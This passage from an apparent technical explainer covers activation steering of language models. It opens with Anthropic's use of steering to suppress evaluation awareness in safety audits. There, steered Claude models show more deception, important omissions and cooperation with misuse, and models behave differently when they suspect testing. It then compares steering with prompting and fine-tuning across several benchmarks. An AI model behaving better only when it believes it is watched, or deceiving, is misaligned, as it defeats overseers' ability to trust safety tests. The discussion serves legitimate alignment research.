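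The kind of misbehaviour that steering causes has changed over time. In Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, it was mostly cooperation with misuse. Anthropic found slightly higher deception scores in Mythos Preview, but none exceeded 4 out of 10. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports large increases in deception, important omissions and cooperation with misuse. In the worst-affected audits, the model often identified a concern in its reasoning and then ignored it in its reply.

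### Hidden behaviour or damage from steering

The Opus 4.8 results are also the hardest to interpret, because Anthropic found that steering along each direction tested measurably reduced the quality of the model's output. The same nominal strength had caused negligible problems in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. One control vector damaged the output so badly that the researchers left it out of their comparison of output quality. Another control vector reduced mentions of testing about as much as the awareness vectors did, so a fall in such mentions doesn't show that a vector targets awareness.

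Anthropic tentatively suggests that evaluation awareness makes Opus 4.8 somewhat more honest and thorough. But if a steered model identifies a problem and then fails to act on it, the steering could also have disrupted the connection between its reasoning and its answer. Comparing against unrelated vectors of the same length doesn't settle this, because vectors of equal length can damage the model by very different amounts. A better control would adjust the strength of each unrelated vector until it reduced output quality as much as the awareness vector does, and then compare how often the model misbehaves.

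Subtraction can also remove too much. If an activation has a projection of 3 on an awareness direction and the edit subtracts 10, the projection becomes −7, which may be well outside the range for real conversations. Capping the projection at its average in real conversations would avoid this.

Even if steering doesn't damage the model, it could cause misbehavior because the direction represents something besides evaluation awareness. Sonnet 4.5's "fake or suspicious content" feature, for example, might help the model notice scams and manipulation in real use. Anthropic raises a similar possibility for Opus 4.6, that the model recognizes attempts at misuse partly by wondering whether it is being tested. If so, subtracting the direction would make the model more gullible than the deployed version. Steering with a control vector about trains can't reveal this problem, because that vector is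 unrelated to suspicion.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that this explanation shouldn't be hard to test. One way would be to subtract the direction while the model responds to realistic requests that it doesn't recognize as tests. If cooperation with misuse still rose, the subtraction would have to be removing caution as well as awareness. The published steering experiments on Claude don't include this control.

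Evaluation awareness may overlap with other traits. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that steering GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with sycophancy features increased its evaluation awareness about as much as steering it with scheming features. If the effect works in both directions, subtracting an evaluation-awareness direction could also change how sycophantic a model is.

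### Awareness that remains after steering

Steering can also understate how badly a model would behave in real use, because it may remove mentions of testing without removing the model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic checked for remaining awareness in Opus 4.6's blackmail test with an activation oracle, a tool that describes activations in words. It applied the oracle to 50 random tokens in each reply and counted the model as aware if any description suggested that it was thinking about an evaluation. Steering almost eliminated written mentions of testing. It also substantially reduced the rate of unwritten awareness, but that rate remained fairly high.

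That rate may be inflated, since one positive description out of 50 is enough to flag a reply. If the tool wrongly mentioned an evaluation for 2% of tokens, and these errors were independent, it would flag 64% of replies from a model with no awareness. Still, the result means that good behaviour under steering doesn't show how the model would act if it believed the situation was real. Damage and lost caution can raise the rate of misbehaviour under steering, and leftover awareness can lower it, so it is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the rate in real use.

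Hua recommended steering more layers of Opus 4.5 until it stopped mentioning tests. A commenter replied that the mentions could also disappear because the model had become less willing to say controversial things, or less able to notice what was influencing it. In Mythos Preview, Anthropic found only a weak correlation between two measures of awareness that the model doesn't write about: projections on an awareness direction and verbal descriptions of the activations.

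Evaluation awareness remains a problem in newer models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, although the effects on behaviour still seemed modest. The company's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 places its analyses of the model's internals in a section on the reliability of the alignment assessment.

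The alternative is to make the tests more realistic, which Anthropic had recommended after the Sonnet 4.5 experiments. For Opus 4.8, its researchers based some audits on real coding sessions by employees and measured how strongly each transcript activated the awareness directions. About 30% of these audits scored no higher than the median real session. The figure would be about 50% if the audits and real sessions had similar scores. Other audits activated the directions substantially more.

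## Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Anthropic steers its models during safety tests because a prompt isn't enough there. Developers can get most other behaviours by asking for them in the prompt or fine-tuning the model on examples. In the first large comparison, in 2025, prompting did much better than steering. The best steering methods now produce a requested behaviour at least as strongly as prompting does, but they tend to damage the rest of the output more.

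### The AxBench ranking

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether each method could make a model work a given concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. The tests used 500 concepts and two models trained to follow instructions, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, most of the trained methods used 72 example answers that contain the concept and 72 that don't. For prompting, GPT-4o-mini wrote an instruction to include the concept, and this instruction was placed before the user's.

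GPT-4o-mini also rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (C), how relevant it is to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The score is the harmonic mean of three ratings, so it is 0 if any rating is 0. In an example from *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the user asks how to look after a wooden table and the concept is the formatting of numbers. The steered model gave numbered steps and a humidity range. The judge rated it 2, 2 and 1, for a score of 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. The prompted model only made a passing comparison to "a number's precise digits". The judge rated it 0, 2 and 1, so its score was 0, although the ordinary average of those ratings is 1.

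The table shows average scores from AxBench, with the activation edits other than LoReFT applied at layer 20.

| Method | What it changes | 2B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | Activations, through trained low-rank edits | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | All weights | 0.714 | – |
| LoRA | Weights, through a trained low-rank addition | 0.641 | 0.602 |
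| ReFT-r1 | Activations, along one trained direction | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference in means | Activations, along one direction | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | Activations, along one direction | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Linear probe | Activations, along one direction | 0.091 | 0.108 |

The difference in means did badly, scoring 0.322 on the 9B model even though Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 steering strengths for each concept. A method would get that score if about one answer in five earned 1.5 and the rest earned 0. Prompting gained more from the larger model than any other method in the table.

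The same directions were excellent for detecting concepts. The difference in means and the linear probe each ranked a text with a concept above one without it about 94% of the time, even though the linear probe was among the worst methods for steering. Li and colleagues had seen the same gap between detection and steering with truthfulness.

AxBench suits prompting because its task is to mention a given concept, and the models have been trained to follow prompts. That doesn't matter to someone who only wants the behaviour, but it means the ranking might not hold for behaviours that are hard to put into words.

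### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder has two vectors for each feature. The encoder vector determines how active the feature is on a given activation, and the decoder vector is what the feature contributes when the autoencoder rebuilds that activation. To steer with a feature, researchers add a multiple of its decoder vector, or clamp the feature's activity to a chosen value. Clamping the activity from 2 to 10 adds 8 times the decoder vector.

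The low score for these features in AxBench was surprising because the 500 concepts came from descriptions of the features themselves. Wu and colleagues partly blame these descriptions, which a language model wrote and which often focus on single tokens instead of broader themes.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this explanation in *Steering LLMs?* by labelling features differently. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by topic, and looked for features that are active mainly on posts with a particular tag. They then steered Gemma-2-9B with the 50 best matches from each site. For several sites, the average steering score was about as high as LoRA's in AxBench but still below prompting's, which also rose with the simpler labels.

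So bad labels explain a good part of the original result. But Jørgensen and Hansen also had an easier task, since they could choose concepts for which a good feature exists. In AxBench, the concepts are set in advance, whether or not a good feature exists for them.

### Flow-based steering

Jin and colleagues replaced the fixed vector with a small network that computes the change to each activation. The network takes the current activation h, a time t and a description of the concept c, and returns a velocity v, which is the direction and speed at which to move the activation. The method then takes N small steps:

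hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) v(hₖ, tₖ, c)

By default, there are N = 3 steps and the overall strength T is 2. If v always returned (1, 0), the three steps would add (2, 0) in total, the same as ordinary steering. But v's output can vary between steps and between tokens, so the path can curve and each token can receive a different change.

The network was trained on about 16,000 concepts and tested on 100 others, with the same steering strength for all of them. It scored 1.015 on the 2B model, where prompting scored 0.762, and 1.113 on the 9B model, where prompting scored 1.091. The network clearly beat prompting on the 2B model, but the 9B result is closer to a tie, because the gap of 0.022 is smaller than the sampling error from testing 100 concepts, which was about 0.04 on the 2B model. The prompting scores also come from earlier work that used a different sample of concepts.

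With ten steps instead of three, the later steps pointed in similar directions (cosine similarities above 0.7), but the early steps pointed in different directions from the later ones (below 0.25). Jin and colleagues conclude that effective steering has to be curved, and that earlier assumptions about the geometry of activations might be incomplete.

The curve is weak evidence about the language model, though, because only the final activation goes on to the next layer. A single straight step to the same activation would have the same effect. The curve shows how this network computes the change. A version trained to take only one step scored 0.837 on the 2B model, which is lower but still above prompting.

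The variation between tokens is a bigger problem for the idea of one fixed direction. The total changes at two different tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.294, whereas a fixed vector would give 1. The best way to introduce a concept apparently depends on what the model is processing at that point. A concept may still have one main direction, since the paths for each concept eventually headed in a direction specific to that concept, and a higher T moved the activation further along it.

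### Better fixed directions

Part of the weakness of fixed directions comes from how researchers build them. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) kept the steering method the same and varied the activations used to calculate the vector. The researchers steered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to mention things like cats or coffee, adopt a style, refuse, or talk nonsense. The table gives the average share of answers that were readable and showed the intended behaviour.

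| Text used to collect activations | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for the behaviour | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Prompt and an answer showing the behaviour | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

Answers that visibly show the behaviour were the worst source, and the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer, was the best. Ye and colleagues then tried prompts that stop just before the behaviour appears, such as an answer cut off after "I feel less stressed with my" in a series of answers about dogs. The last tokens of these prompts worked even better when the prompt also included an explicit instruction and complete examples.

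One proposal is that a good steering vector captures what the model is about to do rather than what the text already contains. This would help explain the AxBench result, because the difference in means there came from finished answers. It may also be why Wang, Miehling and colleagues, who used finished replies too, failed to remove general refusal. The percentages are optimistic because each is the best result across many layers and steering strengths.

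A steering vector can also pick up unrelated content from the examples. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, remove some of this by comparing the target concept with many others. They subtract the average activation for all concepts from the target's average, then keep only the part of the difference along directions where the target's activations vary more than the others'. Suppose the difference is (3, 4). Along the first axis, the spread is 10 for the target and 2 for the others, and along the second it is 6 and 20. Subtracting the others' spread from the target's gives 8 and −14, so the method keeps only the first axis and the vector becomes (3, 0).

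To test this, they built a dataset in which about 90% of the examples came from one topic. The steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306 without the filter and was 0.543 with it. The table shows their main results for Gemma-2-9B. AxBench scores go up to 2, and the others up to 100.

| Method | AxBench | TruthfulQA | Personality traits | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 79.5 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
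| Prompting | 1.03 | 71.9 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Difference in means | 0.48 | 84.8 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Filtered direction | 0.84 | 92.2 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

Xenos and colleagues found that prompting was best at making the model mention a topic, but the filtered direction was better at making it answer truthfully or express a personality trait or emotion. This held for the Llama and Qwen models they tested. One fixed direction can therefore beat prompting on some behaviours, but the comparison favours steering because they tuned the steering settings for each concept and used only a short instruction for prompting. Better prompts might narrow the gap.

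### Side effects

The AxBench score covers only relevance and fluency, but steering can also affect knowledge, reasoning and safety. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) compared 23 methods on eleven measures of side effects, including maths, general knowledge, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. No steering method on either Gemma-2 model expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing larger side effects on average. This held for more than 99% of random weightings of the eleven measures, and for about 90% when the weights were concentrated on a few of them.

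The table shows some results for the 2B model. The first three columns give changes on AxBench's 0–2 scales for English prompts. The last column gives the share of the overall improvement that remained on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
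| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| Flow-based steering | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 43% |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

A-PSR, from *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), is a steering method trained to imitate the effect of a prompt. It learns a direction for every layer and varies the strength from token to token. It had the largest gain in the table, and on the 9B model its side effects averaged 12% of each measure's range. Prompting expresses the concept less strongly, so someone who needs as much of the concept as possible might reasonably accept A-PSR's side effects.

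Flow-based steering did much worse here than in Jin and colleagues' own tests, at least on relevance. One likely reason is that Yang and colleagues trained it on 500 concepts instead of 16,000. Jin and colleagues had found that it needed somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts to outperform prompting on new ones.

At low steering strengths, a few methods had the side effect of slightly raising scores on the knowledge test MMLU. Steering the opposite way removed or reversed the gain, which suggests that the effect comes from what the direction represents and not just from disturbing the model.

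*SteeringControl* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2025) studied such links between safety-related behaviours. It used 17 datasets to test five steering methods on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each method targeted harmful answers, bias or hallucination, and the study also measured ten untargeted behaviours, such as sycophancy, moral judgement and political views. The paper defines effectiveness as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves, so raising accuracy from 60% to 80% counts as 0.5. It calls the changes in other behaviours entanglement.

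No method was best in every case. How well a method worked and how much it changed other behaviours (its entanglement) both depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour, and a poor combination could change them severely. By default, the researchers had already discarded any direction that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much, so passing that check doesn't rule out side effects.

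### Variation between models

Most steering studies cover a handful of models. *Steering off Course* (Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three published methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse.

The most detailed results are for DoLa, which doesn't use a direction. It favours words whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one, on the theory that factual knowledge emerges gradually. On TruthfulQA, it raised the share of probability on true answers from 0.41 to 0.52 in the original Llama 7B, from the model family its inventors had studied. It made no difference to Mistral 7B or OLMo 7B, and in Qwen 2 72B the share fell from 0.63 to 0.46. Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues found that true and false answers usually start becoming likely at the same layer, so comparing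 layers does little to distinguish them.

The other two methods are closer to steering along a direction. Function vectors add a vector that represents a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and task vectors replace the activation at one layer with the activation from a prompt that contains examples of the task. The researchers tried every layer for both methods, and for function vectors they also tried up to 1,024 heads and strengths from 0.5 to 64, but performance still varied widely between models. A direction that works in one model is therefore only weak evidence that the same method will work in another, even one of similar size.

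### When steering is worth the cost

Steering requires access to a model's activations, so people who can reach a model only through a text interface can't use it. It also usually requires searching for a layer and a strength for each behaviour. Adding a fixed vector takes almost no extra time, but flow-based steering increased the 2B model's text generation time by about 50%.

Changing the logits is another way to control style, and it takes less compute. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, count which words are typical of a style, such as simple or advanced text, and raise the logits of those words when the model already gives them a high enough probability. When Llama 3.1 8B rewrote texts for one of three reading levels, a judge model identified the intended level 84.5% of the time, compared with 37.1% for prompting. They used the base model,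 which isn't trained to follow instructions, so prompting was unlikely to work well.

Steering has some practical advantages over prompting and fine-tuning. A developer can adjust its strength continuously and switch it off without retraining, and a difference in means needs only a few examples for most of its effect. Steering's effect may also last longer than a prompt's. Xenos and colleagues tested five concepts in 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B. The share of replies that were fluent and still included the concept fell from 93% to 80% with their filtered direction and from 91% to 71% with a system prompt. Ordinary difference-in-means steering started at 36% and fell to 10%, mostly because the model got stuck repeating itself.

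For research, steering is useful mainly because it can test what a direction does. A feature may be active on every post about baseball for an incidental reason, such as the way those posts are written. If strengthening the feature makes the model bring up baseball in answers about other things, the "baseball" label is probably right. Jørgensen and Hansen value steering mainly for this. They describe it as "controlled damage", and the damage makes steering less useful in a product but still informative about the model. Prompting would be a better way to get the model to talk about baseball, but it wouldn't show which direction was responsible.
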